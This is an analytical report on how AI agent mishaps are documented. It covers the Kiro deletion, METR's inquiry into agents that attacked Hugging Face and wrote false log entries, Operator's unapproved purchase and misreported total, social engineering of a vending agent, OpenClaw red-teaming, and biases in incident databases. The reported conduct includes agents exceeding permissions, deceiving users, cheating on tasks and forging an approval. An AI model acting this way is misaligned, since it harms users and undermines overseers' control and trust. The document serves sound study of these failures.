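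Amazon does not deny in its published reply that Kiro deleted the environment. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", which acknowledges that they were. Amazon also lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards added afterwards. It had said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which is a narrower claim than saying that nothing happened. Both of Amazon's statements could be true if an internal system failed and no customer noticed.

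Amazon argues that any developer tool or person working by hand could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo responds that an AI agent made the error, even if a person could have. Docker, a software company, rejects the label "user error", arguing that giving an autonomous agent such broad access was a structural decision rather than a slip like a typo.

The excessive permissions explain why the deletion was possible. They don't explain why the agent chose deletion as a repair. Four pieces of evidence could settle most of the dispute:

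- Kiro's activity log, with the engineer's request, the agent's plan and any approval
- the history of the permissions, including who granted them and whether the engineer knew how far they went
- Amazon's internal review of the outage, which TechRadar says the company never published
- a rerun of the same task on a copy of the system, many times with Kiro and many times with engineers who have the same permissions

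If the log shows that the engineer ordered the deletion, Amazon is right to call the deletion user error. If the engineer approved a plan without reading it, the agent proposed the deletion and the engineer failed to stop it. If Kiro never asked for approval, the unnamed sources are right about its behaviour, even though someone had set the permissions wrongly. The rerun would test Amazon's broader argument. If Kiro deleted the environment in 30 of 100 attempts and engineers did so in 1 of 100, the choice of tool would matter.

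On the public evidence, Kiro probably deleted the environment, because Amazon had a strong interest in denying that claim and did not. It is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion. Either way, the outage counts as an agent mishap, because the agent's action harmed Amazon's systems against Amazon's wishes. The dispute affects what cause an incident record should list.

### Why a company that discloses more looks worse

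METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 3 come from an OpenAI blog post and 21 from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's tests and behaviour.

The number of public cases for each company depends partly on how much the company disclosed, so it can't reliably show which company had more problems. METR included every individual incident that a public document described in enough detail, which means a company could stay out of the catalogue by writing vaguely or not at all. The catalogue has seven times as many public cases for Anthropic as for OpenAI, and none for Google or Meta, but Anthropic supplied most of the descriptions.

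Suppose one company has 200 incidents and describes 20, while another has 800 and describes 4. The second company has four times as many incidents but appears five times safer if readers count only the published ones. If customers and journalists compare these counts, the first company has a reason to describe fewer incidents next year.

The 18 cases from METR's evaluations are also a partial count. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It warns that it cannot rule out "much more severe incidents" that companies never reported or never caught.

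That warning applies to one of the catalogue's more reassuring findings, that none of the 44 cases involved an agent effectively disabling monitoring or erasing the evidence. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. However, if an agent had hidden its conduct successfully, the case would be unlikely to reach the catalogue. The finding therefore applies to the known cases and is little help in estimating how many others exist.

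METR collected the catalogue for a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which depended on the companies' cooperation. Under the terms in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of any non-public information, and it could redact or anonymise information about itself. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These terms may have persuaded the companies to reveal more, but they make the catalogue unsuitable for ranking them.

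### What access to the logs added in the Hugging Face case

METR's work on the Hugging Face attack is the best example so far of outsiders checking a company's account against its logs. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

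They used this material to answer questions that they couldn't answer from Hugging Face's records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness in each test program, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

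The logs also showed a problem with the test itself. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the specified way, and METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. These findings don't excuse the attack, but they give a far more useful account of its cause than saying that the models misbehaved.

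METR's access improved during the investigation, which was originally planned for two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by a search for signs of the intrusion that could easily have missed agents that used the board without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of which were already in the first set. The researchers then drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, the data captured a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

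METR states several limits:

- OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The message boards that agents had used since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July were out of scope.
- The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.
- The researchers could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the main model.
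- OpenAI could redact non-public information. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.
- METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes that took time to notice. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

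The logs were not entirely reliable either, because at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had produced. The false entries METR found were small and obvious tests, but it cannot rule out subtler ones. The table in the previous section ranks a full activity log as the strongest form of evidence, but that ranking holds only if the agent can't write to its own log.

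METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it was worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its drafting and redaction. Before this investigation, METR had called for independent inquiries that would also trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and assess the developer's planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR expected such a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

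## What staged tests by journalists and researchers can show

Some journalists and researchers set up agents of their own to see how they behave or fail. In such a *staged test*, the tester chooses the task and the permissions, and often supplies the provocation too. Testers can keep the records without asking anyone, whereas METR needed OpenAI's permission to read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. They are also watching for trouble, so fewer failures go unnoticed than in ordinary use. But journalists have little to report when an agent does its task correctly, so published tests lean towards failures, much as users' posts do.

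### The egg order

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, tried out Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address, as he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and he didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

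Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the minimum order there was $20. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later he got a card alert on his phone. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking for his approval, and fees and a tip brought the bill to $31.43. It also misreported the total as $19.68. Nobody intervened before the eggs were delivered.

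OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which required user confirmation before any purchase. The admission makes it unlikely that Fowler approved the order and forgot. OpenAI also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests it knew of other cases, but it did not say how many.

An ordinary user would share most of these conditions. Fowler didn't try to trick the agent, and many people save their cards with shops and walk away from a slow task. His remark about adding eggs may have steered Operator towards the checkout, but any shopper could make a similar remark. The main differences were that Operator was still a preview for subscribers who paid $200 a month, and that he could get a statement from OpenAI. The AI Incident Database's description of *Incident 1028* calls him simply "the user".

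Fowler also listed errands that went well, including a restaurant booking and a change to a Facebook privacy setting. He names eight tasks in all, and one, a search for eggs, ended in an unauthorised purchase. A mishap rate of one in eight can't be inferred from this, because he doesn't claim to have listed every task. He also mentions saved cards only for the egg search, so it may have been the only task that could have led to such a purchase.

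### The newsroom vending machine

The Wall Street Journal's test, in November and December 2025, involved a great deal of provocation. Anthropic had been running small shops in its own offices with an agent called Claudius, and offered the newspaper a machine. Joanna Stern, the columnist who looked after it, describes the test in an article that To Vima republished. Andon Labs, a startup that develops businesses run by agents, supplied a cabinet with a fridge and a touch screen, but no sensors or locks. Claudius set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers on Slack, a chat service, while Stern filled the shelves. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

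Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague cited a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it had broken that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

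After a week a newer model took over, with a second agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. This worked until Long produced forged board papers that suspended the chief executive's powers. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Andon Labs ended the test after three weeks.

The loss had passed $1,000 in the first round. Slashdot reported "hundreds" in its headline, possibly because the newspaper returned the PlayStation. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 spending limit, so either a person approved the order or the limit failed. If a person approved it, Claudius wasn't solely responsible for that part of the loss.

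A shopkeeper who lets an agent bargain with the public would face several of these conditions, especially customers who profit from deceiving it. Few would apply to someone who uses an agent alone, since she has no reason to deceive it with forged documents. Her agent might still lose track of its rules when its context window gets too full, which Anthropic and Andon Labs offered as a possible explanation. The number of tasks may also have mattered. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune in June 2026 that its agent is very good at a single task but "gets a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use.

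*Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared at Anthropic's own shops as the experiment went on. The staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, and Anthropic turned to the newsroom for "an adversarial environment we didn't control". This evidence comes from the model's maker, and the tools and instructions also changed during the experiment, so comparing the shops with the newsroom can't isolate the effect of hostile customers. Still, the newsroom's losses are probably a poor forecast for a shop with honest customers. Claudius also behaved oddly without hostile customers, exchanging messages with its chief executive about "eternal transcendence" until morning on some nights.

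Other outlets can easily omit such conditions when they retell a test. In *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, Wilkins presents the model as Anthropic's most advanced. But Claudius ordered the PlayStation and the fish in the first round, when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had already replaced in its own shops.

### Twenty researchers against six OpenClaw agents

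Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) kept much fuller records in *Agents of Chaos*. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents and tried to break them. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, could use email and Discord, and could rewrite its own instructions. All had unrestricted shell access, some with administrator rights.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in the web version of the study that these permissions went beyond OpenClaw's defaults. The permissions also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. The test was safer than ordinary use in one respect, because an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all the files and passwords stored there.

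The study presents eleven case studies and five more in which the researchers' attacks failed. The eleven also include a success, in which one agent taught another to download research papers. Another concerns a model provider whose service cut off replies on politically sensitive topics.

In the first case, Natalie Shapira told a secret to someone else's agent, Ash, and pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It said it could reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution, and she approved this twice. Ash wiped its local mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website. The headline of The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* features this case but omits the two approvals.

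Newspaper tests seldom give much space to attacks that fail, and without these cases a reader might think that the agents obeyed everyone:

- An agent decoded a hidden instruction to spread a false alarm among other agents, and declined to post it. It also withstood more than 14 variations of a related attack.
- Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender's address, even when Shapira explained that it was a harmless exercise.
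- Jarvis, an agent that had earlier handed over an email containing a social security number, refused to alter a bank account number in stored emails.
- Two agents rejected a message from a researcher who posed as their owner and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts.
- One agent warned another that a researcher's requests followed a suspicious pattern. The second agent promised to be more careful, but the researchers found no lasting note of this in its memory.

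Shapira and colleagues don't count the agents' rejection of an impostor as a full success. The impostor claimed that someone else had taken over the owner's Discord account, and the agents checked this by asking that same account. If the claim had been true, the person who had taken over the account would have received the question.

The researchers also describe a false alarm of their own. Two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange, and the owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. If the owner had posted a screenshot that evening, the exchange could have entered the public record as a runaway loop.

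The failure closest to everyday use appears in the description of the set-up rather than among the sixteen cases. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had specified when to stop. Fixing this took several days of revised instructions. Nobody had attacked the agent, and many users would give an agent the same instruction.

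### Showing that a failure can occur and measuring how often it does

All three tests show that certain failures can happen under the conditions the testers describe. Their evidence is also better than the evidence behind most users' posts. Fowler had a card charge and an admission from OpenAI, and Shapira and colleagues published raw logs of the conversations and the agents' sessions.

One example proves that a failure can occur. To measure how often it occurs, testers have to count every attempt, including those in which nothing goes wrong, and the attempts have to resemble the use that the rate is meant to describe. Shapira and colleagues write that their goal was "not to statistically estimate failure rates".

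Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of causing a failure, and the attempts don't affect one another. The chance of at least one failure in k attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each message has a 1 per cent chance of persuading a vending agent to give away its stock, a customer who sends three messages has a 3 per cent chance of succeeding, and a journalist who sends 140 has a 76 per cent chance. Either success could lead to the same news story, and a reader who doesn't know how many messages were sent can't work out how likely each one was to succeed. These figures assume that the messages are independent, but in a real conversation they affect one another, since a good negotiator builds on whatever worked before.

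The choice of what to count can also greatly change the result. In one of the eleven cases, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" kept in an online document, and later added harmful instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash had complied with all of them. The attack's success rate was therefore about 50 per cent per attempt but 100 per cent per instruction.

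It is just as hard to infer a rate from good behaviour. If an attack works 19 per cent of the time, 14 independent attempts will still all fail about once in twenty. The split of eleven cases to five also does not mean that the agents failed 69 per cent of the time, because the researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded in a new private channel.

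A staged test can yield a rate if the testers count all their attempts, as the UK AI Security Institute did with 122 runs of one test. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) draws on more than 1,200 rounds of attack. In the initial access category, 18 per cent of attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and 64 per cent against a variant called AutoClaw. All the percentages in this category are multiples of one eleventh, so it probably contained only 11 test cases, in which case one different result would change a percentage by 9 points. The percentages also measure only how often attacks succeed, so estimating how often OpenClaw users suffer a break-in would require knowing how often anyone attacks them.

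### When staged tests protect users

The main argument for staged tests is that they find faults before users are harmed. Shapira and colleagues compare their method to penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. Other people can also repeat a staged test, which they cannot do with a real incident such as a user losing her files.

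Finding a fault early protects users only if the damage stays inside the test and someone then fixes the fault. Even a careful experiment can cause damage outside the test. The agent Ash named six researchers in a public post without their consent. Shapira later posed as Ash's owner and had the agent send a defamatory warning to its entire mailing list. OpenAI's test in July 2026 did far more harm. Its agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, as Scientific American reported, and attacked Hugging Face.

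Fixes are difficult to confirm without another test. OpenAI told AARP that ChatGPT's later agent mode asks for permission before a purchase. But Operator was already supposed to do that when it bought the eggs, so the rule alone doesn't show that the problem was fixed. To check, someone would have to repeat Fowler's request many times with a saved card. The newsroom did run a second round, and the newer model and its chief executive gave in to the same journalist.

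Whether outsiders can repeat a test depends on what they can access. Anyone can give Fowler's request to a current agent, but they would be testing a newer product. The newsroom's version of Claude had fewer guardrails than the public models, so only Anthropic could arrange a close repeat. The OpenClaw study is the easiest to reproduce, because the agent software is open source, four of the six agents ran on a model that anyone can download, and the logs preserve what people typed. But the researchers upgraded OpenClaw partway through, and the agents had accumulated memories from days of conversation, so fresh agents might respond differently to the same messages.

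## How incident databases favour dramatic cases

When an AI agent spent $31.43 on eggs Geoffrey Fowler didn't want, he wrote about it in a national newspaper, and the AI Incident Database has a record of it. Another shopper with the same loss would probably have complained to the shop and left no public record. Mishaps tend to enter a database because they did serious damage or happened to someone with an audience. How strongly a database favours such cases depends on where its staff or software search and which reports they reject.

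### How three collections take in a case

The AI Incident Database grew out of press coverage. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant searched Google with keywords from an existing set of links and read the promising results on the first three pages. The assistant left out cases that were hypothetical or academic, or that had caused no real harm. The page calls the rest "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

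Today anyone can submit a source, and the editors also search for cases themselves. Before creating a record, an editor checks whether there was a specific event involving harm or a credible near harm, whether an identifiable AI system helped cause it, and whether the evidence is adequate. Many cases never reach this review. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told Booth for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that people submit only some of those.

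Software selects the entries in the OECD's monitor. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event. The monitor retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model filters out those that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one classifies the rest. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the label that most of its articles received. The OECD's methodology page says in one place that this produces about 10 entries a day and in another that it produces 30, so between 1 and 3 per cent of the AI events produce an entry.

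An event needs press coverage to be listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, but it need not have caused harm. The monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026. Recent entries included a speech in which SoftBank's chief executive warned that superintelligent AI could become "super dangerous", and a combat drone's first fully autonomous flight, which harmed nobody. The monitor's models labelled both as hazards, and they labelled a North Korean missile test an incident, although the summary mentions no injury or damage. Weapons and famous executives make the news even when nothing goes wrong, but an agent that almost empties a user's bank account does not if the user stops it and tells only her husband.

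Heavy coverage can also produce more than one entry for the same incident. A data leak at Hyundai Capital, a South Korean lender, has its own entry and appears again in an entry about attacks on several Korean banks. Both entries mention the same 146 loan agents.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower subject and a stricter rule of evidence. Its curators searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needs a source that someone fetched and a verbatim quotation from it that establishes the event. The curators quarantined another 52 leads that had no fetchable source and excluded them from all statistics.

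The rule excludes rumours, but also true stories recorded only in a post that the user later deleted. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that the source made the claim.

The registry's publisher, Enkrypt AI, sells AI security products, which gives it a reason to look hardest for attacks. Anaconda (2026), a software company, announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI. The registry's creators work at Enkrypt AI and declare a conflict of interest that could affect both what they collect and how they label it. Readers can check a record against its linked source, but it is much harder to check which leads the staff never looked for.

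The registry's most useful feature is that it separates realized harm from demonstrations. When a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite instructions to change nothing, a real party lost data. When researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, they documented a weakness but no victim. Kumar and colleagues count the two separately:

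| How the case became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the 487 records are vulnerabilities or demonstrations in which hardly anyone was harmed. Only 184 records involved realized harm, so treating every record as a harmful event would more than double the count.

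The mix of cases can also create a false link between autonomy and harm. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, 8 per cent of those about simple assistants involved realized harm, against 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of cases. The shares ranged from 34 to 45 per cent, with assistants at 42 and fully autonomous systems at 45.

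Collections that draw on similar material can still choose different cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents. The first had 16 incidents with "agent" in the title and the second had 20, but only six incidents appeared in both.

### Which mishaps the AI Incident Database turns away

The database's rules exclude four kinds of mishap that are probably common among agents. Atherton and McGregor present the rules as defaults that editors can depart from when a case warrants it.

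Minor inconveniences don't qualify as incidents. If an agent files an invoice in the wrong folder and its user spends four minutes looking for it, the database won't include it. Without such a threshold, every software defect would count as an incident, and records of real harm would be hard to find. The threshold isn't especially high, since a corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can meet it. But a small error that recurs a hundred thousand times may do more harm in total than one wiped server, and repetition alone doesn't make it an incident. Under the guide, even thousands of complaints about an outage don't make it an incident unless someone documents a consequential effect. A study that reports a pattern without identifying individual events is classified as an "issue" rather than an incident.

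The database also leaves out errors that have no consequences. If a legal research tool invents a court decision, the error counts as an incident when the lawyer files the document, but normally not when she notices the invented decision in her draft. This rule keeps the collection focused on what AI does to people, and nobody could collect every wrong answer anyway. However, the tool fails in exactly the same way in both cases, and a record of only the filed documents can't show how often such tools invent decisions or what share of the inventions lawyers catch.

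Proofs of concept are excluded unless someone used the weakness to cause harm or came close to doing so. A laboratory can produce as many demonstrations as it has time for, so including them would make the count measure researchers' productivity. As a result, someone who follows only the incidents learns about a weakness after an attacker has used it, although the demonstration may have been public for months. The Agent Incident Registry avoids this delay by keeping demonstrations in the same catalogue under a separate label.

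There is also a reason to leave out events that a built-in safeguard stopped. Otherwise, a product that blocks a hundred dangerous deletions could have a hundred records, while a rival without protection would have only the deletions that someone reported. But engineers could use records of blocked deletions to learn which safeguards work and how often agents need them.

This last rule is hard to apply to agents because many of them request confirmation before deleting anything. If a user who clicks "no" is like the worker in the guide who cuts the power to a dangerous robot, the event is a near harm. But the user could also count as part of the safeguard, since the prompt exists to get her answer. The guide says that an AI system may include its human operators, so an editor could defend either reading.

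Near misses are valuable because they often have the same causes as accidents and differ only in luck. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) states that mature high-risk fields monitor near misses systematically, and that no widely adopted equivalent exists for AI.

Even if the AI Incident Database started accepting near misses, it would find few unless users and companies also started to report them. The Agent Incident Registry does accept near misses, yet of its 92 safety failures without an attacker, only 5 ended without realized harm. Agents presumably come close to causing harm more often than they cause it, so most near misses must never reach a curator. Kumar and colleagues write that "controls that hold are seldom reported", and for 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how the safeguards performed.

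### The 2026 batches and the Kosovo records

From May through July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 records. Atherton placed 11 of them (7 per cent) in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The group includes the Summer Yue inbox incident, the attack on Hugging Face, a trading bot that transferred $200,000 in tokens after someone tricked it with a message in Morse code, and a Meta support bot that reportedly enabled takeovers of prominent Instagram accounts. Judging by their titles, six of the eleven involve an attacker or a fraudster, and few involve an agent that simply did a task badly.

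Atherton's count of 11 can't be reliably compared with the previous batch, because he describes the groups as editorial and their boundaries overlap. In that batch, from February to April, he counted 7 agentic and operational failures among 109 new records and put 5 cybersecurity cases in a separate group. The later batch combined the two subjects. The count rose by more than half if the earlier cybersecurity cases are left out, but if they are included, it fell from 12 to 11, and the share fell by about a third from 11 per cent. Atherton also processed several agent cases from late July after the cut-off, and these will add to the next batch.

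The earlier seven cases show what kind of ordinary mishap gets recorded. One agent reportedly deleted a user's entire D: drive, another a folder with 15 years of family photos, and another the production database of PocketOS, whose software serves rental businesses. A fourth wiped the infrastructure, database and snapshots of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Total losses like these are easy to notice and to put in a headline. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) even includes the speed in its title. In one clear exception, an agent called DisMech completed a small programming task that its project had set aside for a newcomer to learn from. The editors created a record even though nobody lost any data, so a case does not have to be dramatic to be included.

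Thirteen of the 148 titles in the later batch name Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. That is more titles than the whole agentic group has. Most concern fake videos and images from election campaigns. Atherton found them by searching the local press after reports about manipulated media around an election caught his attention. He had similarly searched Balkan news for the previous batch, which is why it contains Croatian cases from 2023 and 2024.

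If he had spent those weeks on forums where people discuss coding agents, the agentic group might have been the largest in the batch. The Kosovo records are useful because they preserve cases that the international press ignored. They also show how many publicly reported cases can go uncollected until an editor looks for them. Nobody has announced a comparable search for agent mishaps.

The same caution applies to the database's long-term growth. Booth reports that the number of incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 passed the 2024 total. Atherton told him that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI.

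### A worked example of severity bias

Suppose that agents cause 10,000 minor mishaps and 100 serious ones in one year. If a database records 0.1 per cent of the minor mishaps and 30 per cent of the serious ones, it will contain 10 minor cases and 30 serious ones. Serious mishaps then make up three quarters of the database, although they were only about 1 per cent of the mishaps that happened (100 of 10,100).

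The distortion follows a simple rule, in which the recording rate is the share of mishaps of a given severity that end up in the database:

recorded serious ÷ recorded minor = (actual serious ÷ actual minor) × (recording rate for serious ÷ recording rate for minor)

With the invented figures, the true ratio of serious to minor mishaps is 1 to 100, but the recording rates differ by a factor of 300, so the ratio in the database is 3 to 1. Dividing by that factor would recover the true ratio, but nobody knows the factor for agent mishaps, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the database recorded 1 per cent of minor mishaps instead of 0.1 per cent, it would hold 100 minor cases and 30 serious ones, and only 23 per cent of its cases would be serious instead of 75 per cent.

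The record also distorts trends. If minor mishaps double to 20,000, the total number of mishaps nearly doubles, but the record grows by 25 per cent, from 40 cases to 50. If serious mishaps double to 200 instead, the total rises by only 1 per cent, but the record grows by 75 per cent, from 40 cases to 70.

### Newspapers and causes of death

The recording rates in the example are invented, but research on news coverage has found a bias in the same direction. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), compared two American newspapers with mortality statistics. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Homicides and disasters also received space far out of proportion to their death tolls, while common causes of death such as diabetes hardly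 appeared.

Readers expect a newspaper to report a murder but not each death from diabetes, so the coverage in two local newspapers from the 1970s wasn't necessarily bad journalism. The articles mislead when someone uses them as a sample of how people die. The OECD's monitor is exposed to this problem because all its entries come from the news, but the two newspapers can't supply a correction factor for news about AI.

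Combs and Slovic could measure the distortion in newspaper coverage of deaths because death certificates provide an independent count. Agent mishaps have no such count, so the same comparison is currently impossible.

Replacing journalists with another source can introduce a different bias. Kumar and colleagues point to a public database of data breaches whose maintainers warn that it over-represents organisations legally required to disclose them. Their own registry favours sources that publish a lot. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Excluding that site raises the share of these records that involve realized harm from 24 to 31 per cent.

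### The case for a record weighted towards serious harm

Defenders of these databases could argue that engineers and regulators care most about serious failures and so need a record that leans towards them. This argument is stronger the more damage a serious mishap does relative to a minor one. If it does 1,000 times as much, the 100 serious mishaps in the example account for 91 per cent of all the damage, and a record in which 75 per cent of cases are serious reflects the damage better than a fair sample would. If it does only ten times as much, the serious mishaps account for 9 per cent, and the record underrepresents the minor mishaps that cause the rest.

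The reply is strongest when the aim is to find new kinds of failure, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind exists. Suppose a new kind has five serious cases in its first year, each with a 30 per cent chance of being recorded. The chance that the database includes at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent.

For example, Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a published set of 1,054 tests for agents. In every test, an attacker hides an instruction in the data that a tool returns to the agent. The registry's 92 safety failures that involved no attacker therefore have no counterpart in InjecAgent, and a developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for them. This finding holds whether the 92 cases are a thousandth or a tenth of all such failures.

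Incident databases are a poor way to spot a new kind of failure while it is still minor. If the failure has caused 50 minor mishaps, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being recorded, there is a 5 per cent chance that the database contains any of them. It would take almost 700 mishaps for that chance to reach 50 per cent. A fault that begins by misplacing files and later destroys archives would probably be recorded only once it destroys archives, when the warning is much less useful.

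Severity often doesn't decide what gets recorded, although the defence also assumes it does. Yue's emails may have been recoverable, and Fowler lost only the price of some groceries, but both people had an audience. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent spectacular events, prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language reporting, and to miss harm inside private organisations. If an agent corrupts a small firm's accounts for a year and the owner keeps quiet to avoid alarming his customers, the damage is serious but almost certain to go unrecorded.

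An incident database that misses many cases cannot confirm that a developer has fixed a problem. Suppose a known fault still causes three serious mishaps a year, each with a 30 per cent chance of being recorded. The chance that none is recorded is 0.7^3, or about 34 per cent, so a year without new records is only weak evidence that the fault has gone.

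## Counting mishaps from posts on X

Incident databases rarely include the minor mishaps that users describe online. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for them on X, in posts with screenshots or shared conversations, and counted 698 separate incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work. Language models did nearly all of the sorting, so the count is reliable only if they sorted the posts accurately.

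### What "scheming-related" covers

In AI safety research, *scheming* is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that the system's user or developer did not intend. The 698 incidents belong to a much wider category, "scheming-related" behaviour, for which either concealment or a misaligned goal is enough. A single action against instructions qualifies even if the agent hides nothing, as in Summer Yue's inbox case. The researchers believe that full scheming did occur in some cases, mostly as deception of users, but write that this is difficult to establish in any individual case.

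Many of the incidents are clearly agent mishaps. One coding agent had to fill a demo account with realistic data, and got around the free plan's limits by writing a paid subscription into the live database. In another case, Claude wrote itself a message approving a deployment, put the site online, deleted files in the process, and then claimed the user had sent the approval.

Other incidents involve only a chatbot. Over several months, Grok invented review queues and ticket numbers for edits that a user had submitted to the online encyclopedia Grokipedia. In another incident, ChatGPT reinforced a person's paranoid delusions. The scoring model recorded the product, the company and the harm for each post, but not whether the system was an agent, so the published totals don't show how many of the 698 incidents are agent mishaps.

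The count also leaves out many agent mishaps. Its rules exclude mundane errors, so an agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder should not appear. They also exclude every post without a screenshot or a shared conversation, and most cases where someone deliberately tricked the agent.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

| Step | Who or what decided | What remained |
|---|---|---|
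| Keyword search | Search terms | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A fast, cheap language model | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring, with 5 out of 9 as the pass mark | Claude Opus 4.6 | 895 posts |
| Deduplication | Text comparison, then a review of larger groups | 698 incidents |

The search matched posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, and contained either a word associated with misbehaviour or an expression of shock. The terms ranged from "reward hacking" to "problem", "glitch" and "wtf", so most results had nothing to do with misbehaving AI. The screening model removed 94.6 per cent of the results. The researchers had instructed it to choose the higher rating when the right rating was unclear, because at this step they preferred keeping irrelevant posts to missing relevant ones.

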